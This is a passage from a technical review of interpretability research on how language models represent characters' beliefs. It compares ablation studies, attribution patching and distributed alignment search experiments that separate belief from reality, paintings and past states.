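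The analogy results make it less likely that the ablation impaired the model on every task, but the size of the entity-tracking effect is hard to interpret because the tasks differ in format. Chance accuracy is about 14% when a model chooses among the contents of seven boxes and 50% when it chooses between two answers, so accuracy has more room to fall on entity tracking.

Belief-specific units could still exist, because the selected 1% could include some units that track objects and others that track beliefs, and removing them all at once would harm both abilities. Adding object-tracking texts as a control condition could separate them, with items such as "The keys were in the bowl. They are now in the drawer. The keys are now in the". To be selected under the minimum rule, a unit would then have to respond more to Tom's false belief than to this plain change of location. The selected units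 would still need to be tested by ablation.

### Why the studies disagree

Jamaa and colleagues found no special role for the units their belief contrast selected, while Tsvilodub and colleagues found a modest one. Their experiments differ in almost every choice a researcher can make:

| Choice | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts per belief or control condition | 10 | 10 | 100 |
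| Activations used | Average over the whole text | Average over the whole text | Last token before the answer |
| Units selected | Highest t | Highest t | Largest significant t, positive or negative |
| Control units | Random | Random, and lowest t | t closest to zero |
| Scoring | Probability of each answer | Letter the model writes | Probability of each answer |
| Belief or mental-state tests | ToMi, with true and false beliefs | Three sets, false beliefs only | Varied sets on which the model beat chance |

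The small number of texts is a likely cause, because noise can easily fill the top 1% when each side has only 10 stories. The token position where activations are taken probably matters too. Averaging over a whole story favours units that respond to names and other words about people, which are common in the belief stories and absent from the standard photograph stories. Using the last token before the answer favours units involved in choosing that answer, so removing them should do more damage. But those units may help with many kinds of answer, which would also fit the entity-tracking result.

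The control units bias the two studies' results in opposite directions. Jamaa and colleagues' bottom units respond strongly to the contrast, which makes it hard for ablating the top units to show a larger effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose control units that respond to it as little as possible, which may make a larger effect easy to show, and they did not report a random control. However, the top units in the Jamaa study compared no more favorably with random units than with bottom units, so the choice of control cannot explain the whole disagreement.

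Scoring by letter could also have hidden an effect. An ablation can disrupt a model's ability to match "A" and "B" with the options, even if the model still favours the right answer. Removing any units, including random ones, could cause this kind of damage. Comparing the probabilities of the answers themselves avoids this problem.

The Jamaa study used only false-belief questions, so an ablation could damage belief tracking without lowering the score if it also made the model favour earlier locations. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a wider range of tests, but many are not about beliefs, so the average does not show how much the ablation harmed false-belief answers.

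The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because an average advantage of 0.06 over the control units would be hard to detect in 11 models. Repeating Jamaa and colleagues' tests with units selected from the LatentBeliefs items would show how much the choice of stimuli matters.

### Choosing units by their effect on the answer

All three studies select units that respond differently to two kinds of text, but such units need not affect the answer. A unit might respond to Tom's name, for instance, without making "bowl" any more likely. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used a different method, attribution patching, which takes both properties into account. It starts from pairs of texts with small differences that change the right answer. A unit's score is

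(activation on the original text − activation on the altered text) × gradient

where the gradient measures how much a small change in the unit would shift the model's preference between the two answers. A unit scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the texts and its response affects the model's choice.

Han and colleagues applied this to 46 tasks in language and formal, physical and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They selected the top 0.1% of units for one task, then disrupted those units during a different task. Disrupting units from social tasks lowered accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on tasks from other domains. For units from physical reasoning tasks, the drops were 16.0% and 4.1%. This pattern is much closer to a double dissociation than any result in the Jamaa study.

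In their main experiment, Han and colleagues also gave each unit the value it would have had on the altered text, rather than setting it to zero. A unit may never be near zero in normal use, so forcing it there can cause errors unrelated to what the unit does. They got similar results with zeros, so zeroing alone probably does not explain Jamaa and colleagues' failure. But the comparison is inexact because Han and colleagues changed units inside each layer, while setting part of a layer's output to zero also removes information that earlier layers put there.

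The separation they found is between social reasoning and other broad domains. Only two of the nine social tasks concern beliefs or goals; the rest concern emotions, relationships and norms. The tasks closest to entity tracking are code exercises, some of which require following a variable's value. None of the tasks involves an outdated photograph or list, so units that respond to any departure from reality could still be among those selected for social reasoning.

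## Swapping activations between belief, non-belief and storyless items

A swap can test what a few directions in a model's activations represent, but the right directions are hard to find because the activations consist of thousands of numbers.

### Distributed alignment search

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a method for this called distributed alignment search. It looks for a small subspace whose exchange between two texts changes the model's answer. Let h be the activations at one token of the original text, and h_donor the activations from a second text, the donor. If the columns of R are k perpendicular directions of length one, the swap is

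h_new = h + RRᵀ(h_donor − h)

Here RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the k directions, so everything else in h stays the same.

To find R, a computer starts with arbitrary directions, makes the swap in a batch of text pairs and measures how much probability the model gives to the donor's answer. It then adjusts R to raise that probability and repeats, without changing the model's weights. Steele and colleagues used about 150 rounds with 16 pairs in each, then tested the subspace on new pairs.

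In a toy example, suppose the model's activations h are (2, 1, 0) for a text in which Anna believes the cup is blue, and (−3, 1, 5) for one in which she believes it is red. The search has found one direction, r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the model answers "blue" when r·h is positive and "red" when it is negative. The blue text has r·h = 2 and the red text has r·h = −1. The swap subtracts 3r from the blue text's activations to give them the red text's value of r·h. This leaves (0.2, −1.4, 0), so r·h is now −1 and the model answers "red". The 5 in the red text's activations doesn't affect the swap, because the third component of r is zero.

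The search makes a large difference in practice. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, a cup had one colour in reality and another in a painting, and the swap was supposed to make the model report the painting's colour:

| What the swap copied | Answers changed as intended |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58% |
| The difference between the average activations for the two contexts | 58% |
| One learned direction | 88% |
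| Two learned directions | 97% |
| Four learned directions | 100% |

A simple probe distinguishes the two contexts by the difference between their average activations, but swapping activations along that direction worked no better than swapping them along a random one.

### How a model looks up what a character believes

Prakash et al. wrote the CausalToM stories because existing tests lacked matched pairs of stories for swapping activations. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque jar with beer and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. The task is to identify what one of them believes a container holds, or to answer "unknown" if that person could not know. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 items it answered correctly. Prakash et al. swapped either all the activations at a token or only a subspace, which they found without distributed alignment search.

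They concluded that the model answers in four steps:

1. It labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance, such as "second character" or "first drink".
2. It copies the character and container labels to the word for the drink, so "coffee" carries "second character" and "second container".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their labels reach the last token. Attention finds the drink word with matching labels and brings back its own label, "second drink".
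4. The model uses that label to find the word "coffee".

Prakash et al. call each of the last two steps a lookback because the model goes back to the story for information only when a question requires it.

The original text asks about Carla's cup, and the answer is "coffee". In the donor text, Carla and her cup come first, and the cup holds tea. Copying the last token's activations from the donor text into the original after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", as expected. But copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is wrong for both texts. This is hard to explain unless those layers hold the label "first drink", which in the original text refers to Bob's beer.

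Some stories also specify whether one character can see what the other does. If Bob can see Carla, he knows what is in her cup. Copying the visibility sentence's activations from such a story between layers 10 and 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the activations of the question and answer tokens had this effect only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither swap worked alone, but both together did. Prakash et al. infer that the model performs another lookback in these layers, which needs matching information at both sets of tokens. They could not establish exactly what it retrieves, because the stories have only two characters.

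These experiments show in unusual detail how a model can connect a belief with its holder, but they are weaker evidence that the process is specific to belief. In the stories described here, each container is filled only once, so a character who misses it is ignorant rather than mistaken. Prakash et al. report that the mechanism extends to BigToM, which includes false beliefs. Other researchers had already found similar order labels in models tracking which attribute belonged to which object, with no beliefs involved. A model could use the same lookups to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which would fit the damage to entity tracking in the ablation experiments.

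A later study, *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also found evidence that models look up beliefs when they answer. It tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, while blocking the models' attention to one paragraph at a time. For correct answers, blocking the paragraph that settled the whole question lowered the answer's log probability by 12 to 17, which cut the probability by a factor of more than 100,000.

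Many of the models' wrong answers would have been correct for a shorter question, such as where Amy thinks the cake is. In those cases, the paragraph that determined the answer to the shorter question usually mattered most (in 81% of cases for one model and 90% for the other). The models had retrieved evidence about the wrong perspective. You et al. did not compare beliefs with outdated lists or pictures, so their results also do not show whether this retrieval is specific to minds.

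### Asserted and derived beliefs

In their July 2026 paper on belief, Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on asserted beliefs and another on derived ones. An asserted item reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is". The derived items are the ones from the first section in which Carol sees only one of two painters. Both kinds of item end with a question about what someone thinks, and the answer is a colour, so they could apply each subspace unchanged to the other kind.

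In base models, which have had no extra training to follow instructions, the subspaces for asserted and derived beliefs each kept 74% to 97% of their usual effect on the other kind of belief, while random subspaces had no effect. The two subspaces had eight dimensions each and overlapped in about three, where they were only partly aligned. In the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, the subspace for asserted beliefs had only 47% of its usual effect on derived beliefs, while the subspace for derived beliefs had 89% of its usual effect on asserted ones. An instruction-trained OLMo 2 model showed no such imbalance.

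Changing the text showed that the two kinds of belief still depend on different information. When Carol saw the other painter instead, the answer changed to that painter's colour in about 99% of cases for both Qwen and Mistral models. Adding a sentence about what Anna saw to items with an asserted belief left the answer unchanged in 100% of cases for Qwen and 95% for Mistral.

Steele and colleagues also combined the two sources of belief in a test of GPT-4o mini. The text first stated a character's belief about the cup's colour, then described somebody painting it another colour. If the character saw this, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time. If the character didn't see it, the model kept the stated colour 84% of the time, so it was not simply repeating the last colour mentioned.

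Comparing asserted with derived items comes close to comparing belief without a story to belief within one. An asserted item is a storyless belief item, while a derived item has two events and a person who misses one of them. But a derived item is a very small story in which nobody leaves, comes back or looks for anything, and the reader has no plan to follow. A subspace that transferred between these items might still fail on a full Sally–Anne story.

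The transfer concerns what a person believes rather than whether that person is mistaken, because neither kind of item isolates a belief that differs from reality. The asserted items do not give the cup's real colour, so Anna is neither right nor wrong. The derived items vary which painter goes last, and when Carol saw the last painter, she is right about the colour.

### Separate subspaces for the colour and the question

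The next experiment puts a belief and a conflicting fact in the same text: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". If the subspace from the previous experiments were specific to belief, swapping it should change only the answer about Anna.

Swapping activations in a subspace trained on answers about belief changed answers about reality nearly as much as answers about belief, and the reverse was also true. Steele and colleagues call this subspace a value slot, meaning that it holds a colour regardless of whether the colour is believed or real. This considerably limits what the transfer between asserted and derived beliefs can show, because the subspace they share also holds plain facts.

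The researchers found the difference between belief and reality at the end of the question, in subspaces that they call routers. "Selectors" may be a clearer name, since these subspaces determine which of the colours in the text the model reports. To find them, Steele and colleagues used donor texts about a different object in a different colour. For example, somebody in the donor text might believe that a bowl is green. They copied a subspace from the end of this text into the end of "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with "red", the cup's real colour. The answer should become "green" if the subspace carries a colour, or "blue", the believed colour of the cup, if it carries only an instruction to report a belief.

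The answer became "blue" every time and never "green". Copying from a donor about reality likewise changed answers about Anna's belief to the real colour. The selector for belief was of little use for switching to reality, and the selector for reality was of little use for switching to belief:

| Model | Effect of the value subspace across belief and reality | Largest effect of a selector on the opposite switch |
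|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 16% |

Both columns give the effect as a share of the subspace's usual effect, after subtracting the random floor. Before running the Mistral and OLMo experiments, the researchers decided that a selector's effect on the opposite switch had to stay below 30% for the two to count as separate. In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, a selector trained with "believes" also worked when the text used "reckons" or "is convinced", so it did not depend on a single verb.

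One control was less successful. Copying the belief selector into a question already about belief should change nothing, but it disrupted some answers in the Qwen models. The researchers suggest that the donor texts produce slightly unusual activations. In Mistral, 67% of the answers were unchanged, compared with 63% with a random subspace, so the control provides little evidence about that model.

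The selectors doubly dissociate belief from reality, which is a substantial result. But each text contains only two colours, so telling the model to report Anna's belief has the same effect as telling it to report whichever colour is not the cup's real one. Anna is also the only believer in the texts. Adding a second character, Ben, who thinks the cup is green could show whether the selector picks out Anna's belief in particular or any character's belief.

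### Does belief share a subspace with paintings and the past?

In their companion paper, also from July 2026, Steele and colleagues compared belief with other contexts that give an object a second colour. They trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind of context, such as counterfactuals ("If things were different, the cup would be blue"), and applied it unchanged to beliefs, paintings and statements about the past.

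| Model | Answers changed in other contexts | Transfer index, with range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81–85% | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 92% | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) |
| Falcon3-3B | 79–84% | 0.71 (0.66–0.74) |

Random subspaces of the same size changed only 28–38% of answers. A subspace trained on statements about the past changed 81–90% of answers even on statements about the future. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred somewhat less well than the others.

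Transfer between beliefs and hypotheticals was slightly stronger than the average between different classes of context in all three models, by 0.03 to 0.09, so the swaps did not show belief to be distinct from the other classes. This agrees with the probe results in the section on transfer.

These results suggest that the subspace applies to any colour that belongs to a context other than the present facts. This is broader than the hypothesis they seem to favour, that a model represents every departure from reality in the same way. "Yesterday the cup was blue" is not wrong about anything, and neither is a painting of a blue cup, so a subspace that treats these like Anna's belief would not be specific to misrepresentation.

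There are two reasons for caution about the transfer. It might come from the value subspace, which holds a colour in any context. Steele and colleagues checked for this with donors in a different colour, as in the belief experiments, but they describe that check only for paintings, not for transfer between contexts. The models are also small, and the belief paper reports that Qwen2.5-3B does not reliably keep a belief apart from a conflicting fact, so it is poorly suited to finding a mechanism that does.

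The derived items, tested on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, provide separate evidence. A subspace trained on beliefs that the model had to infer from what Carol saw also controlled inferred colours in paintings, with 99.6% of its usual effect. Transfer averaged 0.88 when both contexts or neither required an inference, and 0.72 when only one did. Much of what looks like reasoning about Carol's view may therefore be a general way of storing an inferred value.

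### The comparison still missing

One paper finds that belief and reality have separate selectors, and the other finds that belief, paintings and the past share a subspace. Steele and colleagues point out that both findings can be true if the model has one subspace for reality and another shared by all the alternatives to it. They leave open whether two of the alternatives have separate selectors.

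A researcher could answer this question with a text that gives a cup three colours. The cup is red in reality, Anna believes it is blue, and a painting shows it as green. The researcher trains one selector on beliefs and another on paintings, then uses each to copy activations from a donor about a belief and a donor about a painting. The prompt is "The cup is", which the model normally completes with "red".

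| Selector trained on | Donor about | Answer if belief and paintings share a selector | Answer if they have separate selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Belief | blue | blue |
| Beliefs | Painting | green | red |
| Paintings | Belief | blue | red |
| Paintings | Painting | green | green |

The donors should again describe other objects in other colours. Replacing the painting with an outdated list would directly test whether the model treats Anna's mistake differently from a mistake that doesn't involve a mind.

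Some existing results suggest that selectors can be quite specific. Steele and colleagues also studied contexts inside other contexts, such as what Anna used to believe or a painting of a photograph. In each case, the value subspace worked for both the inner and the combined context, while the selectors did not substitute for each other:

| Combined context | Effect of the value subspace across contexts | Largest effect of a selector on the other context |
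|---|---|---|
| A past belief | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| A painting of a photograph | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| A photograph of a painting | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| A painting within a belief | 0.97 | 0.02 |

Second-order beliefs (what one person thinks another believes) showed the same pattern, although each half of that result comes from a single model. If a model has separate selectors for present and past beliefs, it could easily have separate selectors for beliefs and paintings. But the search trains each selector to distinguish two particular contexts, so it may favour directions that differ between them. The researchers acknowledge that their method isolates this difference "by construction".

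### Why can a probe find what a swap does not change?

The activations for a colour word contain information about its context, even though the value subspace changes answers about both belief and reality. In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, a probe that Steele and colleagues fitted to these activations distinguished believed colours from real ones with 100% accuracy in every layer from 1 to 28.

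The two results are compatible. Let c be 1 for blue and −1 for red, and let f be 1 for a belief and −1 for a fact. Suppose the activations at the colour word are

h = c·u + f·v

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length one. A probe can read f perfectly by computing v·h. But distributed alignment search looks only for directions that change the answer to the donor's colour, and u is enough for that. Swapping u copies the colour and leaves f alone. The search would find u whether or not the model ever used v.

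A probe can also read f easily, because one sentence contains "believes" and the other contains "In reality". A probe that succeeds from the first layer may be detecting little more than those words.

However, the model could still use v in a way that this swap does not test. When the question asks what Anna thinks, attention may select the colour word marked as a belief, much as Prakash et al.'s model selects the drink word with the right labels. The model would then need the mark to find the colour, even though the mark is not part of the colour. A researcher could test this by exchanging only the v components of the two colour words, so that "red" carries the mark for belief. If the model uses the marks, it should now complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "red". Steele and colleagues say that the attention mechanism must be tested before anyone can equate their selectors with Prakash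 et al.'s lookups.

Other recent work has found information that a probe could read but interventions did not reliably control. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines how committed a model is to its next action while it reasons. A readout of the activations predicted this commitment fairly well (rank correlation 0.77, against 0.64 for a baseline that used only the length of the reasoning). But pushing the activations along the corresponding direction worked no better than pushing them along a random one, and transplanting parts of the activations did not give reliable control either. According to the paper, the representation might still matter, because the interventions covered only certain layers and directions.

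It helps to test the steps separately. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tests whether information about a constraint is present in the activations, whether it reaches the decision, and whether patching it in corrects the answer. To pass the patching test, the patch must shift the model's preference by more than a fixed amount when the constraint applies, and by no more than that amount when the constraint is absent. A belief experiment could apply the first limit to questions about Anna and the second to questions about an outdated list.

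### Could the learned subspaces be mere fits?

A search for something that changes the answer may succeed without finding anything the model uses. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the search is allowed to transform the activations in any non-linear way before the swap, it can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. On a task about which of two named people receives something, their swaps worked 100% of the time even in language models with random weights, which cannot do anything useful.

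Steele and colleagues reply that their subspaces are linear, and Sutter and colleagues agree that this particular problem does not arise for linear maps. But a linear subspace can mislead in another way, by activating a route that the model does not normally use. Suppose b is 1 when the right answer is blue and −1 when it is red, and consider three numbers in the activations:

- x = b, which later layers ignore.
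- w = b, which they use.
- v = 0 in every ordinary text, although the answer would change if v did.

The model answers "blue" when w + 3v is positive and "red" when it is negative. The search might choose the direction halfway between x and v. Swapping that direction from a red text into a blue one changes x from 1 to 0 and v from 0 to −1. Now w + 3v is −2, so the model answers "red". The swap succeeds even though neither x nor v affects the answer in ordinary use.

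To show that the model normally uses their selectors, Steele and colleagues removed them while it processed unaltered texts:

| Model | Correct about belief, before and after removing the belief selector | Correct about reality, before and after removing the reality selector |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 96% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

Removing the wrong selector or a random subspace had little effect. This is good evidence that the selectors matter, though the Qwen model already made many mistakes before anything was removed.

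Ablation does not fully answer the objection. In the toy example, removing the chosen direction changes v to −0.5, so w + 3v becomes −0.5 and the answer is wrong after ablation too. If the model used w + 1.5v instead, the swap would still work, but ablation would leave the answer unchanged. Ablation therefore detects only some misleading subspaces. Another check is whether the activations after a swap still resemble those from ordinary texts, where v is never −1.

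The results for reality are also odd, because the ablation made the models switch to what Anna believed. These models usually give the real colour when a question does not specify belief or reality, so one might expect them to keep giving it if the ablation had only erased the instruction to report reality. Setting the selector to zero may itself have pushed them towards belief. Replacing it with its average over both kinds of question would be a fairer test.

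Steele and colleagues report ablating only the selectors for belief and reality, not the value subspace or the subspaces that transferred between beliefs, paintings and the past.

### How far the results reach

Both of Steele and colleagues' papers are preprints, and no other group seems to have published a replication or critique of either as of early October 2026. Their swap experiments used models with about 3 to 24 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The texts come from a few templates, mostly with four possible colours, and each belief experiment used only 72 to 96 new items for testing. Some results also depended on the choice of items. In the experiment with a belief and a conflicting fact, Qwen2.5-7B passed the accuracy checks on only one of five samples, while the 14-billion-parameter version passed on all five.

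More importantly for separating belief from story structure, the texts are single sentences or very short scenes. None is an unexpected-event story, so the experiments cannot show whether any of the subspaces responds to surprise. They also do not compare a character who leaves with one who stays while keeping the final belief the same. The subspaces work without a full story, but nobody has tried transferring them to one.

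*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) is the closest later study to a belief transplant. It examines transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but these ones predict sequences produced by interacting agents. As the networks became better at prediction, they developed separate linear representations of each agent's belief state in their activations. The researchers replaced one agent's representation with its counterpart from another sequence and checked whether the predictions moved towards those for the other sequence. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions, which suggests that the network had learned a continuous relationship between beliefs and outcomes. The experiments with Anna lack this comparison, in which one agent's belief is replaced and the other's is left alone, although the agents here are not characters in a story.
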